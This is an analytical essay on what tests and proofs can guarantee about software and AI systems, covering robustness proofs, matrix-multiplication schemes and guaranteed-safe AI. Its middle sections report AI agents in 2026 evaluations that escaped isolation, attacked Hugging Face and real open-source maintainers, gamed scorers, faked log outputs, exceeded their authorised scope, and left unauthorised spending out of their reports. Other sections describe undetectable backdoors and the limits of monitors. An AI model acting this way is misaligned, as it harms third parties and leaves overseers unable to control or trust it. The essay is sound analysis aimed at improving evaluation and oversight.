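Most verified results belong to neither group. Nobody gains a harmful ability from a proof that 593 spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, a correct sorting routine, or a smaller adding circuit. Someone who wants to do harm can use such things, as they can use electricity, but has little to gain from a better version. These results are hazardous mainly when they are wrong, and checking reduces that hazard. Reviewing the intended use of every proof and program would take a lot of work and make the few cases that matter hard to find among the rest, as with the 10,000 false alarms.

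A more useful filter is whether a correct result would give someone a harmful ability that they lacked and could realistically use. That depends on the result and the state of the world, so exempting whole subjects doesn't work. Nearly all of pure mathematics would pass this filter, but a fast method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers would let whoever had it recover the secret keys of anyone who still relies on RSA. A verifier could check each of its answers with one multiplication.

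## Does passing an evaluation show how a system will behave in use?

People can check a factorisation before they rely on it. But an AI agent that edits files, sends messages or spends money often acts before anyone has checked the action, so its owner wants to know in advance how it will behave. Developers usually test this with an evaluation, in which they run the system on a set of tasks and score the results. The artifact being checked is then the system itself, and a good score is evidence about actions it has not yet taken.

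### What clean runs prove

Suppose testers run a system n times and see no failures. As with random tests of a program, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n if the system fails in a fraction p of its runs. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05    so    p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above that limit, fewer than one in twenty sets of 3,000 runs would be free of failures.

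A system that performs a million tasks a day could meet this standard and still fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million clean runs.

The calculation holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose a system always fails on one type of request, which makes up one in a million test requests but one in a hundred requests from real users. There is a 99.7% chance that 3,000 test runs will include none of these requests, in which case the testers will report a failure rate of at most 0.1% when users will see a rate of 1%. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure and that no run influences another, and both assumptions failed in the summer of 2026.

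### A proof for a neural network

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. For neural networks, the property people most often try to prove is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x if every input within a distance ε of x gets the same label as x. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single number in the input:

```
if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i, then label(x′) = label(x)
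```

A 32 × 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If ε allows each number to change by at most 1, there are up to 3^3072 possible images, which is more than 10^1465, and one proof covers them all.

A toy network shows how a tool can prove this. The network takes one number x, computes a score of 3x for "stop sign" and 2x for "speed limit", and outputs the label with the higher score. With x = 0.55 and ε = 0.15, the input can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The stop-sign score then lies between 1.2 and 2.1, and the speed-limit score between 0.8 and 1.4. These ranges overlap, so the tool can't yet rule out a change of label, and it splits the input range in half. Between 0.4 and 0.55, the stop-sign score is at least 1.2 and the speed-limit score is at most 1.1. Between 0.55 and 0.7, the stop-sign score is at least 1.65 and the speed-limit score is at most 1.4. The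 stop-sign score is higher in both halves, so the label is "stop sign" for every input in the range.

Splitting input ranges takes far more computation when many inputs can vary. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 cases, but halving all 3,072 ranges of a small image gives 2^3072. For such networks, the tools instead split on units inside the network, many of which output zero whenever their input is negative. They also use tighter bounds that account for how quantities vary together.

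Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem has a time limit, and the networks vary widely in size:

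| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Conventional classifiers for the same size of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generator of road images, joined to a network that judges them | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG16, a classifier for larger photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

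The table lists the problems the tools attempt, some of which they fail to solve. The largest network comes from a 2022 benchmark, and some of its 18 problems change only a single pixel. The transformers are the networks in the table most like today's language models, which commonly have billions of parameters. The designers made the benchmark's transformers shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

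A proof of robustness at an image x certifies that changes to x of at most ε don't change the label, but it doesn't certify that the label is right. If a network misclassifies an image of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and does the same for every image within ε of it, the network is robust at that image. The competition's two transformers classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. A new photograph of the same sign from another angle also usually differs from x by far more than ε, so the proof doesn't cover it. People therefore try to prove robustness at a sample of images, and the share of successes is only statistical evidence about other images.

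Rounding weakens the guarantee too. Many tools check the network as if it computed with exact numbers, but the real network rounds them. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. In 2026 they ran every proposed counterexample on fixed versions of the software and allowed no tolerance on the input. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on a very close case still depends on that software.

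The tools can also be wrong. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers usually learn that a claimed proof is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, an entrant, sometimes reports that a property holds when its search has found no violation, and its developer describes these results as unsound. Vibecheck's developers built the tool, which placed second, over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The penalties give some reason to trust Vibecheck, but the competition tests its answers on these problems without checking its code.

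Robustness has a simple formula because the input is a list of numbers and the output is one of a few labels. An instruction to an agent has no obvious ε, or limit on how much the input may change, because changing one word can reverse its meaning.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A dishonest developer can make testing far less useful than the 3/n rule suggests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on past applications it held back. But the company has built in a backdoor, and it sells applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change so that the model always approves them.

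Their theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. Software updates and online payments already rely on this assumption. If it holds, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and anyone with the trainer's key can then get whatever output they choose by slightly altering any input. Someone without the key who can only query the original and backdoored models cannot find, in any feasible amount of time, even one input on which they differ.

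In black-box testing, where testers see only inputs and outputs, every test the bank could feasibly run gives the same result on the backdoored model as on one without the backdoor. The bank's 3/n limit on errors among ordinary applicants is still valid, because altered applications almost never occur by chance. But it doesn't protect against an applicant who has bought the advice, just as random tests of a chip don't protect against someone who knows a long trigger. Even seeing some altered applications wouldn't help the bank make others.

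Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two simple training methods. Under other cryptographic assumptions, even someone with the finished network and all its training data cannot feasibly tell whether it contains a backdoor. These methods are much simpler than those used for large language models, so the result does not settle whether inspecting a language model's parameters could reveal a backdoor.

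This stronger result also limits robustness proofs. Suppose one of these methods, used honestly, produced a classifier that was robust everywhere. In the backdoored version, every input has a near neighbour with the wrong label, so no sound tool could prove that version robust. A fast, sound tool that certified the honest classifier would therefore distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. So no such tool could certify the honest classifier, even though it was robust.

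Customers have some defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. They can require proof that the training followed an agreed procedure, with random choices the trainer didn't control, though this works only if they know which procedure to ask for. They can also add random noise to each input before giving it to the model, which helps if they know roughly how much the attacker alters inputs. Training the model a little further may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

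The theorem applies to a trainer who sets out to deceive, but a model's behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use even when the trainer has no such intent. In 2025, researchers reported that some models were increasingly able to recognise when they were being tested.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

An agent's score normally records whether it completed the task. Researchers have tried penalizing side effects when training agents, but a benchmark that scores only the result doesn't measure those effects. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before and after release, ran into this problem in July 2026.

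According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the investigation found no resulting harm. A score based only on whether the agent solved the challenge would not have reflected any of these actions.

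Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs between them. Even if those five were identical, that result would rule out only failure rates above about 7%.

These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would act this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages, accounts and files on a public website that later agents found and used. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. But some agents went outside the task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

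The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI agrees that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but it had not expected actions this extensive or severe. It had not told the agents to stay off other people's systems, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI can't tell when the agents understood that their actions were real, and its evidence so far is mixed. The test therefore shows what these models can do under permissive conditions, but not how often the public versions would do it.

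### The attack on Hugging Face

A larger incident happened earlier that month, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

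Mistakes in the benchmark had given many of these agents impossible tasks. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to also check how they got the answer, and much of their collective effort went into defeating that check, which OpenAI had never switched on. If the agents had simply submitted their answers, they would have received passing scores even on the impossible tasks.

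The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR concluded that their main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions and thought the agent was looking for benchmark solutions. METR has better evidence on motive because its investigators read the agents' reasoning. On either account, the agents were trying to get a higher score.

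The incident also undermines the assumption that testers notice every failure. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records METR examined, an agent had made a command appear to return something other than its real result. These all looked like small trials, but the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed more elaborate ones. An evaluator who judges an agent by its log has to include the logging system in the trusted base.

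METR's investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR judged that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour.

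### A model that got better and worse

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model also inaccurately reported what it had done.

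Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved at completing complex tasks. It was less likely to stop before finishing a job, but more likely to carry on without asking permission or to use outside services when that might be unsafe. Someone who looked only at task scores would have preferred it to its predecessor.

The two changes may be connected. An agent that gives up less easily gets past more obstacles, including limits on its authority. AISI lists persistence among the causes of its incident, and OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack warns that persistence can amplify misaligned behaviour. Jain said it is difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

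OpenAI's tests caught the problem in this case because it had measured scope and honesty separately from task completion. But the test results apply to one version of the model. Earlier in September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the next version reversed that improvement.

Users can't rely on an agent's own reports to reveal unauthorized actions. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report, so someone who checked only the report would not have known about it.

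### Can monitoring and staged release fill the gap?

Developers can reasonably reply that they don't rely on tests alone. They release a system to a few users first, watch what it does, and extend access if nothing goes wrong. One example is the restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). For users outside the test group, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs automatic filters, and searches for abuse afterward.

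Staged release addresses the main weakness of the 3/n rule, because the inputs come from real use. If a first group of users completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, the 0.1% limit applies to tasks like theirs, and any failure would have affected few people. But the first users are seldom typical. A company chooses people it trusts for early access to dangerous abilities, so their requests reveal little about what attackers would try. The next stage is also larger, and a 0.1% failure rate over 300,000 tasks would mean 300 failures.

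Staged release also comes too late for the incidents of 2026, all of which happened during testing or training. OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test to measure the model's full abilities. AISI had done the same for the same reason, and now warns that harm can come from agents in internal research as well as from public misuse.

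Monitoring can work before release, and it detected AISI's incident. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and shut everything down within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and the alarm came from general network monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the agents.

Responding quickly matters as much as detecting the problem. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in, IBTimes UK reports. The court has not yet tested this claim. A monitor that only raises an alarm is enough when people can reverse the damage, but it is much less useful once an agent has sent a message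 or published code.

AISI is building monitors that can block an action as it happens, and is limiting which parts of the internet its test agents can reach. It argues that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Blocking an outside address at the network level guarantees that a model cannot reach it, however the model behaves, as long as the restriction has no flaw. The agents in OpenAI's July test got out through a previously unknown flaw.

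Outsiders also have difficulty judging how well monitoring works, because they see only the failures that companies disclose. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly reported only 27. Even if that is right, those incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks.

In November OpenAI agreed to give four independent organisations access to its internal models, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess the alignment and monitoring of models during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

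Assessors can test a monitor by planting violations and counting how many it catches, but the 3/n rule applies to the monitor as well. If it catches all 30 planted violations, it could still miss up to about one in ten, and that limit holds only for violations like the ones the assessors thought of planting.

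## Where do the domains that can be fully specified end?

For a few problems, a short list of equations covers every way an artifact could give a wrong answer, so nobody has to guess what might go wrong. Matrix multiplication is the clearest example.

### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices A and B, a computer combines the rows of A with the columns of B. The top-right entry of the result, for instance, is a11·b12 + a12·b22. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the ordinary method takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, set out as follows:

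```
p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)            p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22            p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11            p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6         c12 = p1 + p2
c21 = p3 + p6                   c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3
```

Anyone can check this with school algebra. Expanding p1 + p2 gives

```
a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22  =  a11·b12 + a12·b22
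```

which is the correct top-right entry. There are 16 ways to pair an entry of A with an entry of B. Each of the four outputs must contain its two correct pairs exactly once and the other 14 not at all, which makes 64 conditions, known as the Brent equations. They involve only the scheme's fixed coefficients, never the numbers in the matrices, so a scheme that satisfies all 64 is right for every pair of matrices. A scheme that breaks one of them gives a wrong answer when the two entries in that condition are 1 and all the others are 0.

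Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a computer can split each into four blocks, apply the seven products to the blocks, and split again, ten times in all. It then needs about 282 million multiplications (7^10) instead of about 1.07 billion (8^10).

### From 49 products to 48

Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 products. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor reduced this to 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 products for complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues mention that another researcher had already announced a similar result. They found a change of coordinates that keeps the 48 products but removes the complex numbers, so the scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2.

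For 4 × 4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 Brent equations, which a computer can check in exact arithmetic. Abhinav Agarwal (2026) did this for a family of 48-product schemes in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*. The check doesn't show whether 47 products are enough for ordinary numbers. Agarwal also proved that any shorter scheme would have to replace at least 13 of the 48 products in one particular member of the family. Small changes therefore can't shorten that scheme, but a quite different scheme might still be shorter.

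Searches continue to find better schemes for other shapes. In *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026), Perminov covered all 680 shapes with sides from 2 to 16 and reduced the best known number of products for 207 of them. His program starts from correct schemes and changes them in steps that keep them correct.

### Accuracy and speed

The Brent equations assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 1 and b22 = 10,000. The top-right entry should be 1, and the ordinary method returns 1. Strassen's method first computes b12 − b22 = −9,999, which rounds to −10,000. It multiplies this by a11 to get p1 = −10,000, then adds p2 = 10,000, so the entry comes out as 0. Real computers keep more digits, so the error is usually far smaller, but errors accumulate as the method repeatedly splits the matrices.

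Two schemes can satisfy the same 4,096 equations and differ in accuracy. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) searched equivalent versions of their 48-product scheme for one that loses less accuracy to rounding. The new version's bound on the largest error grows as n^2.335 for n × n matrices, compared with n^2.628 for the earlier version. The new version was also almost always more accurate in tests on random matrices. The theoretical ranking depends on the measure of input size. These bounds use the square root of the sum of the squared entries, but if one uses the largest entry instead, Strassen's method has a slightly better bound than the new scheme.

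The more accurate version also needs many additions. The table shows the cost of multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices if each method keeps splitting until it reaches single numbers:

| Method | Multiplications between entries | All arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07 billion | 2.15 billion |
| Strassen's seven products | 0.28 billion | 1.97 billion |
| The more accurate 48-product scheme | 0.25 billion | 2.51 billion |

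At this size, the scheme with the fewest multiplications uses the most operations in total. It would need fewer operations than the ordinary method for matrices of more than about 2,200 rows. Real programs avoid much of the overhead by switching to the ordinary method for small blocks.

Operation counts don't determine running time, which also depends on how a program moves data through memory and how much it can do in parallel. Perminov leaves both speed and rounding errors to future work. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) times a partial version of Strassen's method at 256 matrix sizes on an Apple M2 processor. It also suggests that a different way of storing the matrices may suit graphics processors better.

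### How much can a specification state?

A matrix scheme therefore has some properties that anyone can state and check completely, some that need a theorem about rounding, and some that need a stopwatch. The same is true of most artifacts, so it makes more sense to grade properties than subjects:

| What people judge | What a specification would have to name | Can anyone state it? |
|---|---|---|
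| A theorem | The statement, with its definitions and axioms | Yes, completely, though it may not be the statement people meant |
| A program, by its outputs | The right outputs for every permitted input, and what must stay unchanged | Yes for sorting or a file format, but not for "write a useful summary" |
| A system, within a model of its hardware and attackers | Everything an attacker can observe or change | People can write a precise list but can't prove that it is complete |
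| A design, by a measured proxy | The measurement, and how closely it follows what people want | The measurement, yes, but only experiments can show how closely it follows |
| A result, by its effect on people | Which effects, on whom, for how long, and compared with what | Only in part, because people disagree about which effects count |

Even in mathematics, some convenient checks fall short of proof. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a computer can check with little computation. If the task is to find an object, such as a grid with certain properties, the computer can check every property. If the task is to find an exact formula for a number known only to many decimal places, the checker accepts a formula that agrees with the known value to as many as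 20 digits. The researchers treat such a match as a confident conjecture. Coincidences do occur. For example, e raised to the power π√163 agrees with a whole number to about 30 significant digits but is not one.

Programs are hard to specify mainly because it is hard to decide what people want, since the inputs and outputs are already symbols. Once a property depends on hardware, a specification also makes a claim about the physical world. The list of branches and memory addresses in a constant-time proof was precise, but Hertzbleed showed that it omitted clock speed. Engineers can, however, change the hardware to fit the list, as they did with the fence.t instruction.

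Nobody can redesign the human body to fit a toxicity model, so a proxy in biology needs testing against the body itself. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* gives, for each kind of evidence, a claim it supports and a stronger one it doesn't. A model's predicted structure for a protein is evidence that the model favours that structure, but not that the protein works in a certain way. If a robotic laboratory's instruments confirm that it made a target compound, that is evidence that it made the compound by those criteria, but not that the material is new or ready for use.

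Effects on people are hardest to specify because specifying them requires value judgments. A school could judge a tutoring program by test marks after a term. Some parents would also care whether the children still enjoy the subject and whether they could manage without the program a year later. The school could measure all three, but it would have to decide how to weigh them, and it couldn't measure the last before the children had used the program.

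### True theorems that explain little

A theorem can satisfy its specification and still be of little use to mathematicians. A program could prove 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever, and Lean would accept every proof. Whether a theorem is interesting or its proof instructive depends on its readers.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

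Many of OpenAI's proofs came with Lean versions, but a representative said the company had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The next day the company withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports. A complete Lean proof would have exposed such an error.

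Other complaints would apply even if every proof were correct. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers found nonsensical explanations, as well as results that other people had already proved. Some argue that mathematicians can't build on a solution if they don't know how the model reached it. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

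Despite these complaints, the results may be important. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal". Unusually, people had edited the manuscript to make it easier to read.

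Mathematicians can also supply the explanation afterwards, as they did for another OpenAI result. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power for which multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations. The ordinary method gives 3 and Strassen's gives about 2.81. Over decades, researchers had lowered the upper bound to about 2.37, and OpenAI then proved that ω is at most 9/4.

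Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, replaced an abstract part of OpenAI's proof with a more concrete quantity and published a version in Lean. They list seven other papers that simplify or extend the proof. Their argument relates matrices to polynomials, because multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each costs about 2a − 1 multiplications. It ends with an inequality that holds for every whole number a:

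```
a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω)
```

For large a, the left side grows as a^(4/3) and the right side as a^(3/ω). The inequality can hold for every a only if 4/3 is at most 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4. Doğan and colleagues also show that a simple tensor known since the 1980s gives a bound of about 2.321 by the same principle, which beats every earlier record. Lean could have confirmed OpenAI's original proof without anyone noticing that this simpler tensor was enough to beat those records.

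The theorem's exponent ignores constant factors, so a method that comes close to n^(9/4) could be slower than the ordinary method for every matrix that fits in a computer's memory.

### Wei and Kleppmann on what AI will take over

According to two widely read arguments from 2025, AI will do best where checking is easy. In one of them, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. He argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, now works generally.

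*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese summary of Wei's essay, lists his five conditions for easy verification. The task has an objective right answer, a check takes seconds, a computer can check many candidates at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the score can rank candidates instead of only passing or failing them. Some tasks take longer to check than to do, as can happen when someone checks every fact in an article. People can make a task easier to verify by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or a test suite.

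Matrix schemes fit Wei's conditions well, as do many of the mathematical problems that AI has solved. Software fits less clearly. In METR's study, one model passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers accepted hardly more of its changes. Wei can answer that the tests didn't track quality closely enough, so the maintainers' task was never easy to verify. That is fair, but his law then predicts progress on whatever the test measures, and someone still has to find out how well the test tracks the quality people care about.

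Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*, mostly on economic grounds, that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. Proving the seL4 kernel correct took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, about half a person-day per line. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof. If language models write the proofs, the cost falls sharply. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. AI-written code also increases the need for proofs, because people would otherwise have to review it all.

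Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification. He considers this progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and he thinks AI can help translate between formal and ordinary language at a manageable risk.

The evidence since then, such as Langley's decoder proof, supports Kleppmann on cost. It supports him less on specifications, since even the best model that Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues tested wrote some unfaithful specifications for small contest problems, which are described far more clearly than most software. His claim that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker also looks too strong after the Lean kernel bug of July 2026. But even a partial specification with a proof can beat a test suite, and he doesn't claim that software will be free of bugs.

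### Guaranteed safe AI

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, makes a more ambitious proposal to extend proofs from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

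Suppose an AI system proposes which power lines to switch on and off in an electricity network. The world model would describe how current flows and how demand might vary, and the safety specification might require that no line ever carry more than its limit. The network would carry out a proposal only if it came with a valid proof, so nobody would need to know how the AI system works or whether it is trustworthy.

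Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", that people want strong guarantees about the physical world, whereas proofs are about symbols. His main argument is that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, one would have to model how it affects a human body, and biologists can't yet completely simulate even much simpler organisms. Even with perfect equations, a prediction would also need accurate measurements of the starting conditions.

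Dickson also pointed out that a buyer can check a proof about a machine in seconds, but would have to inspect the hardware to learn whether it matches the design, and inspect it again later in case someone has altered it. Inspecting chips presents the same difficulty. He didn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time, because an AI capable of doing so might already be dangerous.

Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can cover a range of possibilities, and the proof then holds as long as reality stays within that range. Buckley and colleagues did this for seL4 when they proved their result for every order in which a processor might access memory. The system can also compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a safe fallback when they differ.

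A model that predicts a wider range of outcomes is more likely to be true, but it makes the verifier less useful. If a power line can carry 100 units and the model predicts a load of 80, give or take 10, the verifier can approve the proposal. If the model predicts 80, give or take 30, the load might reach 110, so the verifier can't approve the proposal, even though it would probably have been safe. For a living cell or a whole society, a range wide enough to be trustworthy might force the verifier to reject almost every action. A fallback also helps only if there is time to use it before the harm happens.

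Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for biology and for effects on people, and much weaker for systems that engineers build and can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows for this by describing many possible levels of rigour for each component. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took a similar approach in 2024, when it committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple. It planned to develop mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI to produce the proofs, and try the method in limited settings such as energy networks. Energy networks allow a direct test of the dispute, because their operators can record each time the measured load falls outside the range that the world model allows.
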